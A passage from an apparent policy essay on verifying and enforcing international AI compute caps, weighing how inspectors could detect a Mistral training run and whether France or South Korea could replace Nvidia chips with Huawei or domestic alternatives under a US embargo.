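Avellar and Grunewald treat a chip's location, its user and its use as three separate things to verify, and their methods for checking use are weaker than those for checking location or user. An auditor can compare customers' stated uses with their line of business, or examine how much computing power a cloud company allocates to each customer. Both methods help when one company rents chips to another. But Mistral would be training its own model on its own chips, so only Mistral would have detailed records.

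Fleet Intelligence also collects performance data, which could help identify training. If thousands of chips run under heavy load together for weeks, they are probably training a model. But the data wouldn't necessarily show whether Mistral was running one large job or several smaller ones, each below the cap. To find out, inspectors would need the cluster's job records or access to its network, and the French government would have to allow it.

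Location data would be more useful before a run began. If the parties to an AI limit had a reliable count of the chips at each site, they would know which few data centers could reach the cap within a few months, and they could send inspectors there.

### Could an ally switch to other chips?

An ally facing an American embargo would first look for another supplier. AMD, Google and Amazon sell or rent out alternatives to Nvidia's chips, but they are American too. The obvious foreign supplier is Huawei, which said in December 2025 that it planned to start selling AI chips in South Korea.

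Huawei's 910C performs about 800 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, roughly a third of a GB300's speed. Mistral would need about 43,000 of them to replace its 13,800 GB300s, along with more electricity and a larger network. If all 260,000 Korean GPUs were as fast as GB300s, replacing them would take about 810,000 of Huawei's chips. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of the 910C in 2026, and Chinese companies want those chips as well. BIS has warned that using Huawei's AI chips anywhere in the world could break American export rules.

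South Korea has its own chip designers. Rebellions, a startup, has a chip about as fast as an H100, and its competitor FuriosaAI sells a slower one. Both companies design chips mainly for running finished models, and neither has supplied a cluster anywhere near the size of the Nvidia orders. Europe is further behind. A new training chip usually takes two or three years to design and manufacture, and developers then have to adapt software they wrote for Nvidia's.

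The United States might be able to control even Korean-designed chips. Samsung and TSMC make them with American machines, so BIS could apply the foreign direct product rule to a sufficiently powerful chip. A supply chain without American technology would take much longer than three years to build.

None of these substitutes could arrive in time to affect a run that takes 84 days. Over a decade, though, an embargo could give allies a strong reason to pay for their own chips, as France had in the 1960s when the United States refused to sell it computers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that the country is best served when "the world’s AI infrastructure is built on American technology". Huang has a commercial interest in that argument, but it applies to enforcement too, because Washington's threat to withhold chips only works while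 allies still want to buy them.

South Korea could also retaliate. SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory used in advanced AI chips, and Nvidia could not easily replace them. France has nothing as powerful to withhold on its own. Europe as a whole does, since the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, but the Dutch government would have to be willing to block exports of the machines on Mistral's behalf.
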